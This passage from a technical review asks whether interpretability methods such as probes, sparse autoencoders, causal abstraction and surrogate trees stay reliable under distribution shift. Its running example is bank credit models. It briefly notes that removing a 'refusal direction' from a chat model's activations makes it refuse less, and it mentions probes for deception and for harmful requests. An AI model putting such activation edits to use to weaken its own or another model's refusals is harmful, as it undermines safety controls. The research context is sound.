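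The changes were also milder than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. Huang and colleagues do not have Llama's training data, so they define a shift relative to the questions they used to find the mechanism. The training data almost certainly included prices in pounds and text with typing errors. The study is good evidence that a mechanism found on one set of questions can help predict answers to others, but it provides much less evidence about extrapolation beyond the training data.

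Another difficulty with using the method in lending is that nobody knows the true rule for which households will default. The rule for whether a price falls within a range is agreed, so a network that carries out both checks properly gives the right answer. Without such a rule, the method could not show that a credit model's prediction is right.

### Must an explanation be causally correct?

These studies judge explanations by different standards. Huang and colleagues consider a feature useful only if the network uses it to produce its answer. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar questions may stop doing so when the questions change. Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation can be valuable if it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if it does not describe how the network produces that behaviour. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked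 red hair to people's response to painkillers without establishing that one causes the other.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise version of the causal standard. Let L be the network and H the proposed algorithm. A change i inside the network corresponds to a change ω(i) in the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The standard requires

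τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change that the translation covers. In the price example, changing the lower-limit check inside the network must have the same effect on the answer as changing it in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues also restrict which translations count, because a sufficiently complicated one could make a network appear to implement an algorithm that has little to do with how it works.

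Meeting this standard on past inputs does not guarantee that the algorithm will describe the network on new ones. An interchange intervention can insert only values that the network produces for some input, so a test based on past inputs misses other states that a new input might cause. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that matches a simple algorithm on all inputs except one. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception describes the network more accurately, but they suggest that the simpler one may be more useful for prediction. Results on the tested inputs alone cannot show which algorithm would better predict the network's behavior on new ones.

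Huang and colleagues found that features whose swaps had the expected effects were generally better at predicting whether the network's answer was right. However, some features in the early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of its correctness, probably because they were easy to compute and the network got them right even when it made a mistake later.

The appropriate standard depends on how the explanation will be used. A bank that tells an applicant why it refused a loan is making a claim about what caused the decision, so an internal pattern that merely correlates with refusals is not enough. Correlation is also not enough if the bank wants to remove a fault from the model, since the ablation results show that removing a part associated with a behaviour can strengthen that behaviour. If the bank only wants to know which applications need human review, a reliable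 correlation may be enough.

But the correlation has to be reliable on the inputs that matter, and Li and colleagues could establish this only because they had many networks and could test them all on the new strings. Causal evidence can be gathered from a single network, which is a considerable advantage, but the 0.24 correlation shows that it may not transfer either. Both kinds of explanation should therefore be used to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied how a language model counts, used its attention patterns to predict a specific failure, and then constructed an input that caused it.

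### From small networks to large ones

The networks trained on brackets and parentheses are convenient to study because researchers know the possible rules in advance and can make inputs for which those rules give different answers. Nobody has a complete list of rules for a large language model, or even for a credit model. Li and colleagues also expect their approach to be harder to use in larger models, where single attention heads matter less. But random variation between models also matters less in larger models, so an explanation of one may apply more readily to another.

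Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that focus on the preceding token in four sizes of the Pythia language model, using nine training runs of each size. These heads appeared at a similar point in every run, after about 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. This suggests that researchers can expect to find some familiar mechanisms in a new model, though perhaps not in the same place. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the study does not show whether the heads had the same function or behaved similarly on unusual inputs.

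Some recent work predicts behaviour without identifying a mechanism. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate model to read one record of a language model's reasoning and predict whether the language model would give the same answer if run again, and how changes to the input would affect its answer. The training labels come from running the language model many times.

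Simple output scores can also provide some of the predictive power that researchers attribute to internal analysis. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a language model that answered yes to every question in a test, so its accuracy was no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for yes and no was larger when yes was correct, and choosing a better threshold for that gap raised accuracy to 81% without using the model's internals. A mechanistic method should therefore outperform an output score with a well-chosen threshold before researchers credit its success to an understanding of the mechanism.

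*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that applies this kind of comparison to difficult mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a language model that solves it correctly, and must predict whether the model would also solve altered versions, such as a triangle problem with different side lengths. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate new versions and their answers automatically. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models.

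The organisers' first results came from an 8-billion-parameter model, on a test where guessing would score 50%. A probe of the model's internal activations was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.2% of the time. These scores varied by 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively, so the classifier may not actually be better than the probe. The probe did only slightly better than guessing. The challenge also leaves out borderline cases, in which the model solves the original problem inconsistently or the changes have no consistent effect, and predictions about ordinary use would have to include them.

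The Fields Model Initiative has scheduled the competition's workshop for 11 December 2026. The results will show how well people can predict a large model's failures on altered problems. However, a method could win without identifying any mechanism behind those failures, because the rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other external signals as well as the model's weights and activations.

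## Do probes and learned features keep their meaning when inputs change?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) and got different answers from the same model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, while those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

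Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random combinations of neurons, and only 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and that sentences with similar meanings are close together in that space. The top ten sentences in any direction therefore tend to share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.

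Some directions did keep their meaning. Within a single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, and an analyst with one collection could not have identified them.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b),

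where x is the network's activations, σ converts any number to a probability, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. Training minimises

−Σᵢ [ℓᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − ℓᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where ℓᵢ is 1 if example i has the property and 0 otherwise. The formula refers only to the labels, so the probe can use anything in the activations that accompanied them. Suppose a bank trains a probe to detect self-employed applicants, and in its sample they are the only people whose income varies from month to month. The probe may detect variable income instead, and the bank will not notice until employees' incomes start to vary too.

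Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a cue of this kind in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes for facts that have changed since a model's training. These changes all come after the training data end, so a probe could score well partly by detecting the year in the prompt. When a controlled comparison removed this cue, the probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the ranking measure used earlier, where guessing gives 0.5. The activations did contain information about outdated facts, but the uncontrolled test overstated how well the probes detected it.

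*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not". A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" could learn whether the city and country belong together, which would lead it to wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency did 37.9% worse on collections of learners' writing they weren't trained on, probably because they had relied on cues such as language and topic.

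### What an autoencoder learns from its data

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a network's activations x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where the second term penalises active features. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activations, and together the columns form the autoencoder's dictionary. Analysts usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, as researchers did with BERT's neurons. A concept that rarely occurs in the training data may not get a feature, because adding one would hardly reduce the total error.

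In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, with the same settings and amount of data. One learned from conversations and the other from the Pile, which is largely web text. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each one reproduced.

| Trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
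|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The autoencoders differed much more than this in how well they represented refusal, which matters for safety. The "refusal direction" is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it makes the model refuse less often. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction better than one feature from the conversation autoencoder did. Its closest single feature seemed to represent references to harm in general, and often responded to words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains a lot of harmful text but few harmful instructions.

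They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, and chance also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that large autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. An autoencoder's list of features is therefore just one possible description of a network's activations.

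Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features make better probes. For each of 113 classification tasks, they trained one probe on a few relevant features and another directly on the activations. For eight tasks they also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them. The feature probes often transferred worse than the probes trained on activations.

In one of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". An automated labeller had described the best feature as "mentions of living rooms". The feature scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text, and it did not respond to the French translation of the phrase. The description was therefore accurate for the English examples but not in general. Removing features that seemed irrelevant raised the scores on two shifted tasks by only 0.024 and 0.052, so accidental cues were not the main reason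 for the failures.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* gives a geometric reason why an autoencoder gets worse on new inputs. Its dictionary covers the directions in which the old activations were strongest, and new inputs may use different ones. If the dictionary covered a single direction and all the new activations lay at 30° to it, the autoencoder would lose sin²(30°), or 25%, of their squared length. For r directions, the paper defines the faithfulness gap as

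Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖,

where Π_new and Π_dec project onto the r strongest directions of the new activations and of the dictionary. It proves that the avoidable part of the loss is at least γΔ²/2, where γ is the difference in strength between the new activations' rth direction and the next.

An analyst can estimate the gap from new activations without labels. The paper's remedy rotates the dictionary to match those activations, and in the paper's tests this preserved fidelity at least as well as retraining on the new data. However, the rotation leaves the encoder unchanged, so a feature that does not respond to French would still not respond to it.

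### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) describes an example with three concepts, of which at most two occur together. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The network has only two activations to represent all three concepts, which is called superposition.

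Suppose concept 1 adds (2, 1) to the activations, concept 2 adds (1, 2) and concept 3 adds (2, −1). A probe for concept 1 that separates the two training pairs by the widest margin will classify the concept as present when the second number is above 2.

| Concepts present | Activations | Correct answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (3, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | (3, 1) | No | No |
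| 1 and 3 (new) | (4, 0) | Yes | No |

A different linear rule, which outputs "yes" when three times the first number plus the second exceeds 11, would be right in all three rows, but the training pairs give no reason to prefer it. If the concepts can also vary in strength, there may be no linear rule that is always right.

Someone who knew what each concept adds could solve the problem by trying combinations. If every concept is either absent or fully present, only 1 and 3 add up to (4, 0). Sparse coding does something similar for concepts of varying strength. For each input y, it searches for the strengths h that minimise

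½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the columns of W are the concepts' directions and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. The search starts afresh for every input, so it does not depend on which concepts occurred together in training. An autoencoder's encoder is a fixed function that training fitted to the old combinations.

Sparse coding recovers the right concepts only under certain assumptions. Few of them can be active at once, W must be accurate, and different sets of strengths must produce different activations. A standard condition for the last of these is that, for some δ below 1,

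(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every h with at most 2k non-zero entries, where k is the largest number of active concepts. The difference between two candidate answers has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition prevents them from producing the same activations. The network also needs enough dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that about 920 would be enough for a million concepts with 100 active, whereas a linear probe would need about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096. These figures leave out unknown constants, so they are only a rough guide.

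In simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the true W was right about 97% of the time on new combinations of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding that learned W from data scored 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more than 500, it did worse than the probe. Autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe. Replacing their encoders with sparse coding helped little because the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

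The advice in the paper's title is premature for large language models because nobody knows their true W. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, an ordinary probe 95.6% and an autoencoder 94.6%, but these tests did not withhold any combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text.

### From short inputs to long ones

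Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. They made the long prompts by adding large amounts of code to short requests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each probe missed and its false alarm rate on long, harmless prompts.

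| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

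The first probe failed because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −1 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a prompt that long, the other tokens could still outweigh a small request.

The second probe learns its weights in the same way as the first but uses the highest moving average instead of the overall average. It missed few long harmful requests, which suggests that the weights still worked for detecting harmful text and that averaging over the whole prompt had hidden the signal. But false alarms increased, because a longer prompt has more places where the score can be high by chance. One design that used the highest single-token score flagged 82% of the long, harmless prompts.

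The best designs reduced both kinds of error. One calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, found another. Training on long prompts worked slightly better overall but cost 22 times as much. In all these cases, Google's engineers knew which shift to prepare for and could create examples of it, whereas a lender may not know how its applicants will change.

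### Why some probes transfer

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a case in which frozen probes remained useful after the inputs changed. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added distracting text and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. A probe read the answer from the model's activations, and the researchers treated disagreement between the probe and the model's output as a sign of error. They then changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or the amount of interference, without refitting the probe.

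Under all three shifts, this signal ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, in each of six models. The average advantage was 0.100, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.136, compared with 0.120 on familiar prompts. With two shifts at once, the signal became worse than the model's confidence in one model. The model's confidence may also get worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the advantage does not show that the probe's own accuracy held up. The probe's confidence alone added almost nothing in the main experiments, so most of the benefit came from comparing the probe's answer with the model's output.

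The training data probably helped, because the researchers paired the words at random in every prompt, so neither the noun nor its position predicted the answer. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a related result for rules that depend on only a few features. If the features used by the true rule and the learned rule keep the same joint distribution, the learned rule stays accurate even if everything else changes. The bank's self-employment probe does not meet this condition, because it relies on variable income, whose link to self-employment changes. The causal variables in the price-range task also predicted errors after the currency changed, which fits this result.

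Probes sometimes transfer better to new data when an analyst restricts which directions in the activations they can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that the directions that mattered most to their deception probes seemed to represent superficial features of the training texts. They asked a language model to judge, from examples, which of the main directions reflected deception more generally, and retrained the probes on those. This closed 78% of the gap to an ideal choice of directions on one new dataset, but only 25% on another.

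Probes for some concepts need more varied training examples than probes for others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds.

| What the probe detects | Transfer, generated conversations | Transfer, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
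| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For all three concepts, a median of 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind of conversation were enough to give half the possible improvement on that kind. The concepts differed in how much examples of one kind helped with another. An instruction probe can fail when the task changes, even if both tasks look familiar, and more examples of the original task would not help much.

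Varied training data is harder to provide when the new inputs lie outside the range of the training labels. *H-Probes* (2026) tested probes that read the structure of a branching tree from a language model's activations. After training on trees one or two levels deep, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 with the correct depth in trees three or four levels deep.

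A probe that ranks cases well can still be impractical to use. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained a probe to recognise the moments before a robot control model failed because something blocked part of its camera image. The probe scored 0.972 on these failures in episodes with the same starting positions as the training data, and 0.689 when the image shifted instead. With a clear image and a threshold set on those same episodes, it still averaged 3.32 warnings per episode.

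## What can be tested before deployment, when future data do not yet exist?

Before a bank deploys a model, it can test the model on past data treated as if they were from the future, or on invented inputs. Past data include real outcomes but cover only conditions that have already occurred, while invented inputs can represent any conditions but their outcomes are unknown.

### Testing on later data

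The most common test trains the model on a random part of the past data and tests it on the rest. If the bank splits two years of monthly mortgage records this way, both parts contain records from every month. The model may learn a pattern that lasted only a few months, such as the effect of a temporary payment holiday, and test records from those months will make the pattern look useful. An out-of-time test trains the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones, so a pattern that has ended no longer raises the score.

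A random split is still the right choice for some purposes. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 datasets, describes two people working with the same transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can use a random split, because the cases to check come from the same period as the training data. The other wants to block fraud as it happens and needs to test the model on later transactions.

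Mortgage records include the same household every month, so whether the bank splits them randomly or by date, the test data can contain households that the model has already seen. To test how the model treats new customers, the bank has to keep all of a household's records on the same side of the split. *Beyond IID* reports that on two datasets with groups of this kind, the model rankings from the wrong split had rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the correct rankings.

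A rolling test repeats the out-of-time test from several dates. With eight quarters of data, the bank could train on the first four and test on the fifth, then train on the first five and test on the sixth, and so on. In each round it should train only on outcomes it would have known at the time. If defaults take up to a year to appear, the bank would not have known at the end of the fourth quarter which of that quarter's borrowers would default.

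Random splits can make models look better than they are. *Aeolus* (2025) compares the two kinds of split for seven models that predict flight delays. On a ranking measure where guessing gives 0.5, random splits raised the score by an average of 0.057. One simple network's score rose from 0.600 to 0.645, but its accuracy barely changed (0.689 and 0.688), so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

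The split can also affect which model a bank chooses. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared random and time-based splits of the same size on eight industry datasets, including one of loan defaults. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had a smaller lead over neural networks on later data than on random test data. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may benefit more from time-related clues that a random split leaks. They also examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test this.

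### How much models lose over time

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. The table shows how models with standard training scored on held-out cases from the training period and on later cases. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting deaths in hospital, which is scored with a ranking measure where guessing gives 50.

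| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Student's sex, from a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field, from a paper's title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

These figures overstate what a typical model would lose, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. They report an average drop of 20%, but the scores in the table imply about 15%. None of the special training methods they tested was consistently better than standard training.

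*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) arranges the results of rolling tests in a grid. The entry M_ij is the performance on period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. A model's decay is the average of the entries with j = i minus the average of those with j > i. On yearbook portraits, the best convolutional networks scored about 93% on the latest period in their training data and 79% on later ones. A small, simple network fell from 69% to 62%. On research papers, most models lost only about 3 points.

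Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best ordinary test score is often the least robust after deployment. But the convolutional networks were still about 17 points more accurate than the simple network on later portraits, so choosing the model whose accuracy fell least would have been a mistake. This advantage shrank over time, and every model's accuracy was close to chance on the most distant years.

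A falling score doesn't necessarily mean a model is out of date, because the later cases may be harder. In Ozechi's fraud study, the F1 scores of all five detectors fell by 24% to 30% between the first and last windows, including that of the detector trained on the last window. The grid allows a fairer comparison because it tests old and new models on the same cases. For a later period j, M_jj − M_ij shows how much worse the old model does than one trained on data up to that period.

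### Holding out a range

An out-of-time test can't include conditions more extreme than any in the past data. A range holdout sets an artificial boundary within those data and tests the model beyond it. Suppose the bank trains a model without the tenth of households that pay the largest share of their income, then tests it on them. If those households pay between 36% and 40%, the test shows how well the model extrapolates up to four points beyond its training range. The test uses real outcomes, but it doesn't show how well the model extrapolates to 41%.

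The result depends on which feature the analyst uses to select the held-out cases. *TMPNN* (2023) reports tests on 308 measurements of yacht hull resistance. Each test held out the cases with the highest values of one feature, roughly a quarter of the data. Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that. Three standard models scored between 0.88 and 0.99 when the held-out hulls had unusual proportions, but between −0.46 and −3.27 when the held-out cases had the highest speeds.

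The difficulty of a test also depends on the direction of extrapolation. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) trains networks on the middle of a diffusion process and tests them on earlier and later times. The earlier times are the harder test because the solution has finer detail there. The problem has an exact known solution, so the researchers can measure the error at any point, which a bank can't do for loans.

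The bank should choose the held-out cases by their inputs, because cases with extreme outcomes can have ordinary inputs. *TabularMath* (2026) uses problems whose answers a program can calculate, and holds out the cases with the highest answers. In one set of problems, 96.2% of the held-out answers were higher than any in the training data. Yet in an average of 82.3% of the held-out cases, every main input was within its training range.

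Leaving a whole category of cases out of the training data may not test extrapolation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that each left out a group of materials, such as all those containing a particular element. A graph neural network had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and boosted trees did in 68%. Most of the left-out materials were in regions that the training data covered well. The models did badly on materials outside those regions, including many compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and more training data helped little or made the results worse. A bank that holds out one city's customers should therefore check how much they differ from its other customers before treating a good result as evidence of extrapolation.

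Range holdouts can also help a developer choose between models. *Beyond Limits* (Garcia and Naets, 2025) proposes selecting a model's settings by its performance on cases at the boundary of the data. In four engineering applications, the models selected this way extrapolated better than those chosen in the usual way but were less accurate within the training range. Most were also simpler.

### Testing an explanation on later inputs

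The same designs work for explanations, with the model's outputs in place of real outcomes. The analyst fits an explanation on early inputs, uses it unchanged to predict the model's outputs on later inputs, and reports how much its fidelity falls.

Slow outcomes make this test easier in lending. Suppose the bank has eight quarters of records and needs a year to find out who defaults. It doesn't yet know all the outcomes for the last four quarters, so it can train the model only on the first four and can't fully test its predictions on the rest. But it already has the later households' inputs, so it can run the model on them and test the explanation.

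The figures below are invented. The old tree is a three-question surrogate fitted on the first four quarters. The new tree is the same size, but the analyst fits it on some of the later quarter's households and tests it on others. The last column shows how often always answering "approve" would match the model.

| Quarter | Old tree | New tree | Always "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, held-out households | 95% | – | 80% |
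| 5 | 94% | 95% | 81% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 82% |
| 7 | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% |

The old tree's fidelity falls by 9 points, from 95% to 86%. A new tree reaches only 92% in the eighth quarter, so about 3 of those points are lost because the model's decisions have become harder to summarise in three questions. The other 6 are lost because the old tree is out of date, and the bank could recover them by fitting a new one. The old tree's 86% is only 2 points higher than the 84% it would get by always answering "approve".

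If outcomes arrived quickly, the bank might train its final model on all eight quarters, leaving no later inputs for the test. It could then train a rehearsal model on only the early quarters and test an explanation of that model on the later ones. This would show how well the bank's procedure for making explanations tends to work, but the final model could behave differently from the rehearsal model.

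A feature attribution doesn't predict outputs for new inputs, so the analyst first has to turn it into a forecast, such as that an extra €50 on the instalment raises the risk score by about 2 points for low-income households. The analyst should write the forecast down before running the model on the later households. As Biderman and colleagues argue, a theory deserves more confidence when it correctly predicts data that nobody has seen yet.

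Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a model and its explanation outside the same range. A neural network learned to predict Californian house prices from data that left out the tenth of homes in the lowest-income areas and the tenth in the highest. A linear surrogate g imitated the network f, and its fidelity was

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

The table shows this fidelity and how far the predictions of the network and the surrogate were from the actual prices.

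| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At low incomes, the explanation became much less faithful to the network, while the network stayed almost as accurate as before. At high incomes, the explanation was as faithful as before, but the network's error rose by 79%. Detecting both failures required measuring both the explanation's fidelity and the network's error.

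Eshbaugh attributes the fall in fidelity at low incomes to the network's nonlinear behaviour there, but the formula for λ may also contribute. Suppose the average squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's outputs is 0.10 everywhere. If the network's outputs have a variance of 0.30 in the middle group and 0.14 in the lowest, λ falls from 0.67 to 0.29 even though the surrogate is just as close to the network. Analysts should therefore report the average squared difference as well as λ.

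### Constructed scenarios

A stress test runs the model on invented inputs that represent a possible future. Before any rate rise, the bank could raise every instalment in its latest records by 6%, recalculate any feature that depends on the instalment, and run both the model and the old tree on the altered records. If the model's refusals rise from 16% to 22% but the tree predicts 17%, the tree understates how much higher instalments increase the model's refusals.

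The bank must separately judge whether the model is right to refuse 22%. It has no outcomes for invented households, so it has to rely on experts. They can reject some results immediately, such as a risk score that falls when the instalment rises and nothing else changes. They will find it much harder to say whether the score should rise by 2 points or 10.

Stress tests can also be falsely reassuring. A random forest's predictions stay flat beyond its training range, so its refusals might hardly change in a severe scenario, which would look like resilience.

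Changing the inputs alone also leaves out concept shift, which *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes as the main kind of change over time in tabular data. The bank can add it to a scenario by assuming, for example, that households paying more than 35% of their income will default twice as often as before. It can then calculate its losses, but the result will be no more accurate than the assumption.

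Some scenarios concern the data supply instead of the customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds known faults to real datasets whose populations have also changed. One such fault is staleness, where a model receives outdated summaries of users' recent activity. Because the researchers create the faults, they can check how well a method estimates the damage. A bank could create a similar fault by feeding its model last quarter's incomes with this quarter's instalments. Even a large set of scenarios leaves inputs between them untested, and only a proof about the whole region could rule out surprises there.

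### The worst-affected group

A high average score can hide a group of cases for which the explanation is often wrong. In the eighth quarter, the old tree matches the model for 86% of households, but that could be 95% in a group that makes up four-fifths of customers and only 50% among the rest. If the rest are the households with the largest instalments relative to income, the explanation is least reliable for the people most likely to be refused. A worst-group evaluation divides the cases by features such as income, region or period and reports the lowest score as well as the average. In Yao and colleagues' yearbook test, accuracy averaged 79.5% over the later years but was 63.1% in the worst period.

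The lowest score can also be low by chance. If the tree's true fidelity is 86% in every group and the bank tests 50 groups of 40 households, at least one group will probably score below 73%. The bank should therefore choose the groups in advance, make them large enough, and retest any apparent failure on new households.

The group on which a model does worst in past data is not always the group on which it does worst later. One method in Yao and colleagues' comparison trains a model to do well in its worst past period. This raised the worst later score from 65.8 to 71.4 for predicting deaths in hospital, but lowered it from 63.1 to 61.0 for classifying yearbook portraits.

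### Why one past shift is weak evidence

A model can pass a test on one change in the data and fail after the next. Yao and colleagues cite a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches, which performed well in 2008 but in 2013 predicted twice as many cases as there were. Later data aren't always harder to predict. In their yearbook test, models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s.

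The bank's own test has this weakness. The European Central Bank cut interest rates in 2024 and 2025, so a test on records from those years mostly shows how the model and its explanation perform when instalments on variable-rate mortgages fall. The rate rises of 2026 increased those instalments. In the yacht and house-price experiments, a good result for one feature or direction did not carry over to another.

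Having data on many households doesn't solve this problem, because they all went through the same rate cuts. The sample size for estimating how often the model fails after a shift is the number of shifts. Suppose, generously, that shifts are independent and equally likely to cause a failure. If the model passes tests on n shifts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of failure per shift is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% after one pass and still 26% after ten. The bank can improve on this only with knowledge about the next shift, for example that it will resemble an earlier one.

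### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued their current guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Besides the interpretability measures mentioned earlier, it lists out-of-time testing among the ways to test a model during development, but it does not mention testing an explanation on later data. A bank could therefore follow the guidance, run an out-of-time test of its model and still not know whether the model's explanations transfer to later data.

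The guidance advises banks to consider further analysis before they extend a model beyond its original purpose. If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices.

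The OCC, which regulates US national banks, states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, which the guidance does not cover. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on monitoring after deployment. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

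Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, a manufacturer of an AI medical device can describe future changes to its model, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A bank could use the same idea for retraining, and decide beforehand how much fidelity its explanations may lose before it has to replace them.

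## Can a model be proved to behave as described over a whole range of inputs?

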